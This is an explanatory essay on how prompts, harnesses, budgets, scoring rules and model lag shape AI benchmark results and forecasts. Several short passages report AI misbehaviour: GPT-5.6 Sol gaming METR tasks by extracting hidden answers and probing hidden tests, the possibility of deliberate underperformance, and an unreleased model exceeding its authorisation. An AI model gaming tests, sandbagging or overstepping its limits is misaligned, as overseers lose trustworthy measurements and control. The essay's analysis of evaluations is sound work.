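This experiment is a well-designed test of the effect of names. It changes only the vocabulary of the problems, not their solutions, so the names must account for the drop. But it is weak evidence about language models in late 2026. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised puzzle, several times the cap. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's Blocksworld plans were close to the shortest possible, and that the model maintained its performance on disguised problems.

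### The prompt

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that researchers made a subset called BIG-Bench Hard by removing some tasks, including every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. In 2022, the 23 remaining tasks looked like a list of things language models couldn't do.

Most of the failures on the list disappeared when the prompt changed. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun, Scales and colleagues gave models worked examples that spelled out the reasoning before the answer. OpenAI's Codex then beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, and PaLM did so on 10. On several tasks, larger models did no better than smaller ones when they gave only an answer, but did better when they wrote out their steps. *Chain-of-Thought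 Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) likewise suggests that this kind of prompt helps most when the model is large, the task takes several steps and the curve of performance against model size was fairly flat without it. A flat curve under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that scale has stopped helping.

The inverse-scaling tasks responded similarly. On four of them, PaLM had kept getting worse as model size increased. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the performance curves for all four became flat or U-shaped.

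*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports that prompt examples with faulty reasoning helped the models about as much as examples with sound reasoning. The models can't have learned valid reasoning from faulty examples, so the prompts probably brought out an ability they largely had already.

Part of the improvement may still have come from weaknesses in the tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces harder successors to those tasks, describes one that asked models to name shapes from drawing commands. Three line commands always meant a triangle, so a model could get those items right by counting commands.

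*DisasterBench* (2026) tested 14 models on the same tasks with five prompting methods for planning, and the best method depended on the model. Scores differed more between strong and weak models than between methods, which suggests that better prompting can't make up for a model that is far too weak. With a method that searches through several possible lines of reasoning, a Gemini model scored 72% and the small Ministral-3B scored 4%. Weaker models mostly did best with a method that alternates short pieces of reasoning with actions, which raised one model's score by 17 percentage points over plain step-by-step reasoning. A tester who uses one method for all 14 models will therefore underestimate some of them.

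### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scores systems partly on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of leaving the model to manage them.

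| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is nearly as large, at 62.7% to 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

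The adapter changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the same limitation. The official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score suggests, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

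Journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness, a mistake TNW admits making in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

A forecast judged by Ana's any-system rule should use the 99.9% figure, because Astra and the adapter together are an AI system that reached that score. Someone who wants to track progress across companies should use 62.7%, since that test puts every model under the same conditions. ARC Prize says the harnesses are useful for two different questions, and it plans to report both scores.

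If a question is worded only as "GPT-6 Astra will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3", two official results would resolve it in opposite ways. The question's author should have named the harness. Without that detail, the 99.9% result is the better one to use, because a genuine success under some reasonable conditions shows that the model can do the task. The conditions here are reasonable because OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

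### The budget

Money can have a similar effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none.

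Even the count of two disproved conjectures depended on an accounting decision. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so the harness charged it at a cheaper model's rates, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded that result because it exceeded the $300 limit, although the harness had given Astra misleading information about its remaining budget.

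Further attempts used larger budgets and different settings. Over all attempts, Astra settled five of the 68. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra settled two of the five in only one attempt out of three. A tester who tried each of those two once would probably have thought them impossible.

Astra's repeated failures on the other conjectures are some evidence that it can't settle them, but not conclusive. It made 172 attempts on 56 of them, about three each, and none succeeded. If it had a one-in-three chance of settling a particular conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

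More successes soon came from elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions were in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

The figures of 2, 5 and 17 suit different forecasts. Two out of 68 is the right basis for comparing models or predicting what $300 will buy. Five is better for judging whether Astra can settle such conjectures at all. The count of 17 comes closest to the any-system rule, but the resolver would first have to remove any solutions that people found without AI. It is also a poor measure of how often AI succeeds, because companies needn't announce their failures.

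Extra tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that on a related benchmark, the system was as accurate with a basic harness as with helper agents or a library of mathematical papers.

### How the scorer treats cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it designed its trial submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

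From the same runs, METR calculated three results:

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how often the model will deliver honest work, but it assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have done the task properly. Discarding attempts that involved cheating fits Harding and Sharadin's account better, because a model that copies the answer isn't trying to do the task. But this leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the resulting interval is too wide to use. Counting cheating as success measures something closer to skill at beating the test.

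METR calls none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. If a forecast asked whether a model would reach a 24-hour horizon by July, changing the scoring rule alone would change the answer. The forecast's author can name METR's standard method in the criteria, but also needs a fallback for a result that METR doesn't trust.

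A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score can understate its ability even if the harness and the scoring are sound.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Sometimes a test records a failure when the system has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a system has fixed each of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

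OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model whose score stopped rising in the low eighties might therefore have solved all the fair problems rather than reached the limit of its ability. The 59.4% rate among the audited problems doesn't apply to the other 362, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make their scores too high.

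Mathematics has similar cases. Epoch AI runs another benchmark of open problems, each with its own checking program, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were removed in July 2026 because their checkers could miss correct solutions. Requiring proofs in Lean avoids this fault, but the model must then write its proof in Lean as well as find it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem. A model could find a proof like that, fail to translate it into Lean for $300, and score zero, the same as a model that could not start the proof.

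### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute over whether a failure came from the models or the test began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

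The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Many readers took this as evidence that the models don't really reason.

Lawsen (2025) replied with several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The strongest is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across with a boat that holds three, so models lost marks for not solving impossible puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues also used impossible problems, but deliberately, and they gave models credit for recognising them. Lawsen's objection invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but it doesn't explain why one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,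 failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. The objection holds for the tallest towers, but ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed by that size.

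A better explanation for some of those middle-sized failures is that one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks only about 36% of the time. The test therefore demands very high reliability, and a model that knows the method perfectly well can still score low.

Finally, Lawsen found that models could write a short program that solves a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This matters under the any-system rule, because a model with a computer could run the program to produce the moves. It is a weaker reply to Shojaee and colleagues, who were testing whether the models could carry out a long procedure themselves. The models must also have seen the program many times, since it is a textbook exercise.

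Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) retested both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When the River Crossing test included only solvable puzzles, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. So the collapse on large River Crossing puzzles was mostly a fault of the test, but the Tower of Hanoi collapse was at least partly real.

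The failure was real for the models of early 2025, however. Corrêa and colleagues later found that GPT-5, without tools, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about operating lifts. That problem is different from the Tower of Hanoi and more repetitive, but the plan is longer than a solution for ten disks. Anyone who still cites the 2025 result as a limit on reasoning models in general would need to repeat the Tower of Hanoi test on newer models.

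### Failures that remain

Some failures have persisted across several generations of models. In Rovers, a planning domain about managing several exploration vehicles, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 45 problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. LAMA, a standard planning program, solved 34. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the same three models solved 11, 14 and 15 problems, and LAMA solved 21. The models had worked examples, a list of common mistakes to avoid and room for tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, so careless prompting and old models are poor explanations for these failures.

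Replacing the names in a planning problem with random ones still makes it harder for AI models, though it doesn't affect a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and 14 fewer with random names, despite using many more reasoning tokens on the renamed versions. Earlier models had much larger drops.

The best models can still fall well short on newer tests. In *MindTopo* (2026), which tests reasoning about properties such as enclosure, separation and knots, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on the reasoning tasks and 49.8% on the planning tasks. An outdated model can't explain these scores. They are weaker evidence of a lasting limit than the Rovers results, because the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a different harness can improve this same model's performance.

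The search for solutions has been widest for the Erdős conjectures. Astra attempted most of them repeatedly with more than the standard budget, other people worked on them, and OpenAI released its proofs in October. At the end of that month, Epoch AI still listed no solution for 51 of the 68. Some of the 51 may need only a few more attempts. But a resolver asked whether any known AI system had settled a particular one could answer no on much better evidence than a single failed run.

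## Which models published tests cover, and which they leave out

Most tasks have had far less testing than the Erdős conjectures. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI can interpret an electrocardiogram or spot a flaw in a contract will usually find a few papers, each testing a handful of models. A failure in those papers should lower her estimate more if the models tested were close to the best ones. The formula for failed searches accounts for this with r, the chance that the tested system has the capability if any system does.

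### How far behind the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this distance across thousands of papers. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models in their titles, and got 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and reported a numerical result.

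The gap for each paper was calculated by subtracting the ECI score of the most capable model it tested from that of the best publicly available model at the time of the test.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with the necessary scores. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and successive major generations differ by about 12. Only 17.2% of the papers included the best public model. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. It was much larger in journal articles (12.63) than in preprints (2.91), so preprints are the better place to start looking for tests of recent models.

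The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best public models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in the papers improved about two thirds as fast. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. GPT-4 was the most common main model in the 2024 papers, and the small gap suggests that little better was on the market when researchers tested it.

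These figures compare models at the time of the test, but the best models have usually improved again by the time a paper comes out. Measured at publication, the average gap grew from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. A resolver using a new paper to judge the models available that month should allow for this larger gap.

### Missing dates and the name "ChatGPT"

The 10.45-point figure rests largely on assumed test dates. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text had usable date information, only 18.4% reported when the researchers ran the test. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication or on the model's release date, whichever was later.

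Suppose a paper on GPT-4o came out in October 2025. If the researchers ran their test that month, the best public model was GPT-5. If they ran it in April, GPT-5 hadn't come out yet, so the gap between GPT-4o and the best public model was smaller. The choice of 180 days as the assumed delay between testing and publication affects both the size of the gap and how fast it seems to grow.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
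|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

In the 746 papers that stated a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Most researchers may have run their tests more than 180 days before publication, which would make the headline figure too high. Or the 746 papers may not be typical. Medical papers stated a date much more often than coding papers (28% versus 5%), and the papers with readable full text were more likely to come from 2023 and 2024. Since the gap was small in 2024, a sample with many papers from that year would have a low median even if the 180-day assumption were right.

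The name "ChatGPT" causes a similar problem, because OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the abstract identified the main model only as "ChatGPT", and Gringras and Salahshoor scored it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They could check this guess in 189 papers whose full text named the model. The guess made the gap too large in 119 of them and never too small.

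The most generous alternative, assuming that "ChatGPT" always meant the best model the product offered at the time, cuts the overall median to 2.21 points. This is probably too generous, since many researchers used an older model. In 75 of the papers that named their model in the full text, the test came after GPT-4o's release, and in 46 of those the model was older than GPT-4o. If every paper that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version is left out, the median is 7.49 points.

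The median stays above zero under all of these assumptions and on two other scales of model capability. Its size is much less certain, with anything from about 2 to 15 points defensible. A forecaster can expect a typical paper to have tested a model weaker than the best public one, but she can't assume it was a full generation behind. If her question depends on one paper, she will learn more by looking up the model it tested than by relying on the median.

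A paper can also fall behind because its authors chose a cheaper model when a better one from the same family was available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 such papers, with a median gap of 12.63 points between the two models. The gap had to be positive because they counted only papers where a stronger model in the same family existed. The median is also sensitive to a single release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the dates used for them are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval allowed. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it excludes this pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

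### Whether negative findings come from older models

Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for the suspicion, common among people who distrust negative findings about AI, that the researchers used old models. They had registered this as a prediction before their analysis. Papers with negative conclusions tested models that were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so there may be no difference.

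Some subgroups seem to show a link between a paper's conclusion and how far behind its models were, but the direction varies. Negative conclusions went with models that were slightly further behind in journal articles and in papers from 2024, but slightly less far behind in preprints and in papers from 2025 onwards. Gringras and Salahshoor ran 14 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few apparent effects are to be expected by chance. They also had trouble reliably classifying conclusions as positive or negative, which could have hidden a small real difference.

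Negative findings go out of date faster than positive ones, even when the models tested are equally old. Under the any-system rule, a genuine success by GPT-3.5 in 2023 still counts, but a failure by GPT-3.5 is little evidence of what the models of 2026 can't do.

Even so, a gap doesn't prove that a negative finding is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any tests on newer models, and they say a stronger model might have failed too. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a case where that is a real possibility. Researchers at Oxford University found that people who asked AI for health advice often got wrong answers. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the study had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2.

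Roose's point is a good reason not to apply the result to "AI" in general. But according to Axios, the wrong answers were mostly due to how people asked their questions. Nobody can tell from a newer model's scores on other benchmarks whether it would ask about symptoms a patient forgot to mention or answer confidently from an incomplete description.

### Conclusions about "AI" and settings left out

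A reader who sees only the abstract often can't tell that a finding is about an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. They give the invented example of a paper that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

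The program that read the abstracts found these conclusions in a little over 40% of papers. It missed about a quarter of them in a sample that two people also coded, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the estimate upwards, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The odds that an abstract would draw such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

Gringras and Salahshoor counted a general conclusion the same way whether it rested on one cheap model or on a dozen of the best, so their count doesn't mean that half the abstracts exaggerate. "Language models still make this mistake" is a reasonable summary if every leading model made it in a careful test. A resolver has to check what evidence each general conclusion rests on.

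Papers often don't report enough about how the model was tested. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 2.2% of the abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts reported whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. For models that can use tools, only 5.6% of the full texts reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their main model. Because the harness and settings can change a score so much, a reader can't estimate d, the chance that the test would have revealed the capability, without a description of them.

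Gringras and Salahshoor also counted how often papers had several weaknesses at once. In fields where readers would expect a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, left out or limited important settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. The figure rises to 36.8% if the last condition requires only a general conclusion or a missing human comparison, not both. Because the rate depends so heavily on how strict the definition is, neither figure is a good measure of how bad the literature is.

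Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their audit's search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. Papers in a sample of those it missed tended to use models at least as old as the ones in the papers it found. The two people who checked the data also agreed on a paper's main model less often than planned, and the audit continued without the pause that its registered plan called for in that case. The choice of main model could affect the result, but probably not its direction. Counting each paper's weakest model instead of its strongest raises the median gap to 14.01 points.

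### Medical studies and their models

Medicine has the most detailed evidence, because several groups have audited its papers. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked whether papers in leading journals described their tests properly. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) looked at how realistic the studies were. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how old the tested models were.

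| Audit | Papers | Period | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 159 from top medical journals | November 2022 to June 2024 | Details of the test that the paper reports | 50.9% gave the date of the test |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,609 on clinical medicine | January 2022 to September 2025 | Realism of the study | 19 prospective randomised trials |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 11,628 from PubMed | January 2023 to June 2026 | Time from the newest named model's release to publication | Average rose from 4 to 18 months |
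| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574, including 6,108 on medicine | January 2022 to April 2026 | ECI gap at the time of the test | Median of 10.45 points in all fields |

Ko and colleagues found much better reporting than Gringras and Salahshoor did in their wider audit, probably because Ko and colleagues looked only at journals in the top tenth, while the audit included journals of every rank. Of the papers Ko and colleagues reviewed, 96.9% named the model's version, and about half gave the date and the exact prompt, but only 6.3% said whether the model could search the web.

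*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covers 137 studies in which a chatbot answered health questions, and 39.4% of them gave the date. Only one described testing or improving its prompts. If a chatbot gave poor advice in one of the other 136, a better prompt might have helped.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues were able to calculate the age of the newest model tested in each of 5,775 papers. The average rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a model that its developer no longer updates keeps getting older. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. By switching to newer models, they avoided a little over half of that increase.

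A longer delay doesn't always mean a larger difference in capability, because the pace of progress can vary from year to year. Both audits find a growing gap, but neither confirms the other's figures.

Randomised trials, the studies that doctors and regulators trust most, tested the oldest models. In the typical trial, the newest model had come out 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months in the typical preprint. Half of the trials that named a model gave no version or other detail that would identify it, and 62% had tested a model family with no new release since the start of 2024. A hospital that relies only on randomised trials will therefore have careful evidence, but about systems it can probably no longer buy.

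Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of models, not the time that trials take. They found that, among studies of model families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other kinds of study. But there were only 22 such trials, and the way the team dated models makes a difference hard to detect. They dated a study of GPT-4 by the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers had used an earlier one. A two-year trial of GPT-4 could therefore look as up to date as a preprint.

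The 62% figure also can't separate the effects of slow research from those of choosing old models, though both probably contribute. A researcher who started a trial of ChatGPT in early 2023 chose a new model, which became old while the trial was running. The name "ChatGPT" is also ambiguous. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put it in the same family as GPT-3.5, but a 2025 trial whose model is given only as "ChatGPT" may have used a much newer one.

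Reviews add another delay because they collect studies that are already out of date. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* covers 142 studies in which GPT-3.5 made up 52% of the models tested and GPT-4 another 30%. Someone who cites a review like this in 2026 may be treating evidence about models from 2022 and 2023 as if it were as recent as the review.

Combining studies can also hide differences between versions of a model. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of language models in mental health care, Zhang (2026) notes that "GPT-4" covered several versions during the review's search period. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The later version may still have had the ability under a different prompt, but a study that used it would have reported a different result under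 the same name. In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree that this can happen and say they recorded the version and test date wherever the original studies gave them.

Specialised systems are almost missing from this literature. Models built for medicine made up 1.63% of the mentions that Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted, and never more than 2.6% in any quarter. The ECI gap can't correct for this, because a system that excels in one narrow field may still score low on the index. A large collection of medical tests that models failed can therefore be fairly good evidence under a top-model rule, if the models are recent, but poor evidence under the any-system rule.

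### Models and abilities that outsiders can't test

So far the comparison has been with the best public model. Companies also have unreleased models, which may be better. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI held this model back because of how it behaved, so the lack of a release doesn't suggest that it was weak. But outsiders can't test it. If a question about "the best AI model" in October 2026 covers unreleased models, the resolver has to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish. A "no" based only on public models would leave out the system most likely to make the answer "yes".

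A company can also publish a model's successes without releasing the model. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many with proofs in Lean. Anyone can check those proofs, and each one that is correct and new shows that some AI system has solved that problem. To learn how often the model fails, an outsider would also need a list of the problems it tried and failed to solve, and the cost of each attempt. Without that list, a theorem's absence from the manuscripts is weak evidence that the model cannot prove it, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model ever tried.

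Even a released model may refuse the task being tested. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI restricts access to the most powerful features. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so its refusal to break into a test server doesn't show whether the model could have done it.

Counting refusals as failures can greatly understate a model's ability. Suppose a model gets 100 security tasks, refuses 60, and solves 30 of the other 40. As a product, it solved 30% of the tasks. It solved 75% of the tasks it attempted, but this may overestimate its ability if the tasks it refused were harder. The test shows only that the model would have solved between 30 and 90 of the 100 tasks if it had tried them all under the same conditions.

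A tester can narrow that range by reporting refusals separately, replacing the forbidden tasks with harmless ones that need the same skills, or asking the developer for a version without the safeguards. Harmless tasks are the easiest to arrange, but they work only if they are as hard as the forbidden ones. Testing an unrestricted version gives a more direct answer, but the developer decides who gets access and may limit what they can publish.

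A regulator may need to know both what the public product will do and what the model can do without its safeguards, because a working safeguard can later fail, and someone who steals a copy of the model may be able to remove it.

Sometimes testers have access to the model but lack tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. METR can measure a horizon only with tasks that the model often fails, so if a model solves nearly every task in the set, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

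A question about whether any model will reach a 40-hour horizon by a certain date could then have no trustworthy measurement to settle it, however capable the models are. In that case, the outcome would depend on the question's fallback rule.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

A single study can be limited by old models, a small sample and the lack of a replication. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without laboratory experience do biology. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others worked without them. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

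These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. With so few successes, one more or fewer in either group would noticeably change the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of working without AI to about 7 points in favour of working with it. The models may have made no difference, but the trial can't rule out that they doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%.

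A trial of this size would also have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result if the models had doubled the success rate. The AI group did slightly worse, which makes a doubling less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The trial gives stronger support to a more limited claim, that in mid-2025 giving a novice these models was not enough to make success in the laboratory likely. Only 4 of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for similar people with the same models and training is unlikely to be above about 13%. The claim would still be true if the models had helped a little, and it is probably what most people want to know about when they ask whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent biologist.

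The models may still have had the necessary knowledge. A participant may have asked the wrong question, misunderstood a correct answer or contaminated a sample while following good instructions. Hong and colleagues tested people and models together, so their result doesn't measure the models alone. An expert might have gained more or less from the same models than a beginner did.

The evidence is weaker for the models of late 2026. A newer model might notice a mistake in a photograph of the experiment, or give clearer instructions for a step that stopped most people. But the main obstacle may have been manual skill, which a better model can't supply. Higher scores on general benchmarks don't show whether a newer model would help more, because few benchmarks involve a person doing hands-on lab work.

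By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The statement "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" is therefore an untested negative claim about current models, even when the trial is cited to support it. A forecaster can still believe the claim, but she should treat the trial as one input to her starting estimate, along with whatever she knows about why the participants failed, and not as a test of the new models.

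A useful repeat would keep the tasks and training the same and give one group the mid-2025 models, one group current models and one group no AI. This would show whether newer models help more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, each group would need roughly 320 participants, about four times as many as in the original trial. Researchers who can't afford that could measure how many steps each person completes, which would also give them information about the participants who don't finish.

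## Expert surveys that asked what is feasible, and the attempts to grade them

When there are no recent tests, people often ask experts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The first survey asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. It used Emil's feasibility rule, so nobody can grade the answers just by looking at what AI systems have done.

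### The question in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that 352 researchers answered in May and June 2016. They were 21% of those invited, and all had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so as few as 24 people considered some tasks.

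AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if any of the labs with the most resources could build a system for it within a year of deciding to do so. The survey told respondents to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to". For example, folding laundry would count if a lab knew how to build the machine but had no reason to.

Respondents answered one of two forms of the question. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are the median answers for five tasks:

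| Task | Even chance after | 90% chance after | Chance within ten years (other respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 years | 6 years | 90% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 5 years | 10 years | 70% |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 years | 5.5 years | 70% |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 years | 10 years | 50% |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 7 years | 15 years | 25% |

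One group gave the essay an even chance of being feasible within seven years, while the other gave it a one-in-four chance within ten. According to Grace (2017), the median respondent thought 28 of the 32 tasks were likely to be feasible within ten years under one form of the question, and 16 under the other. Anyone grading "the experts" therefore has to choose which group to use.

### The grading of 2023

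In February 2023 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, graded the first group's forecasts. He couldn't observe what the best labs would have managed if they had tried, so he checked whether an AI system had done the task and its developer had said so publicly. Because the definition allowed a year of building time, he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI had done after 6.5 years.

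Any task that a lab has done and disclosed is feasible, but labs may not have attempted other feasible tasks, or may have done them in private. Judging feasibility by disclosed results therefore tends to undercount feasible tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, avoided this problem by asking when milestones would be achieved and made public. A grader can check this against the published record, but the forecasts then depend partly on what companies find worth doing and announcing.

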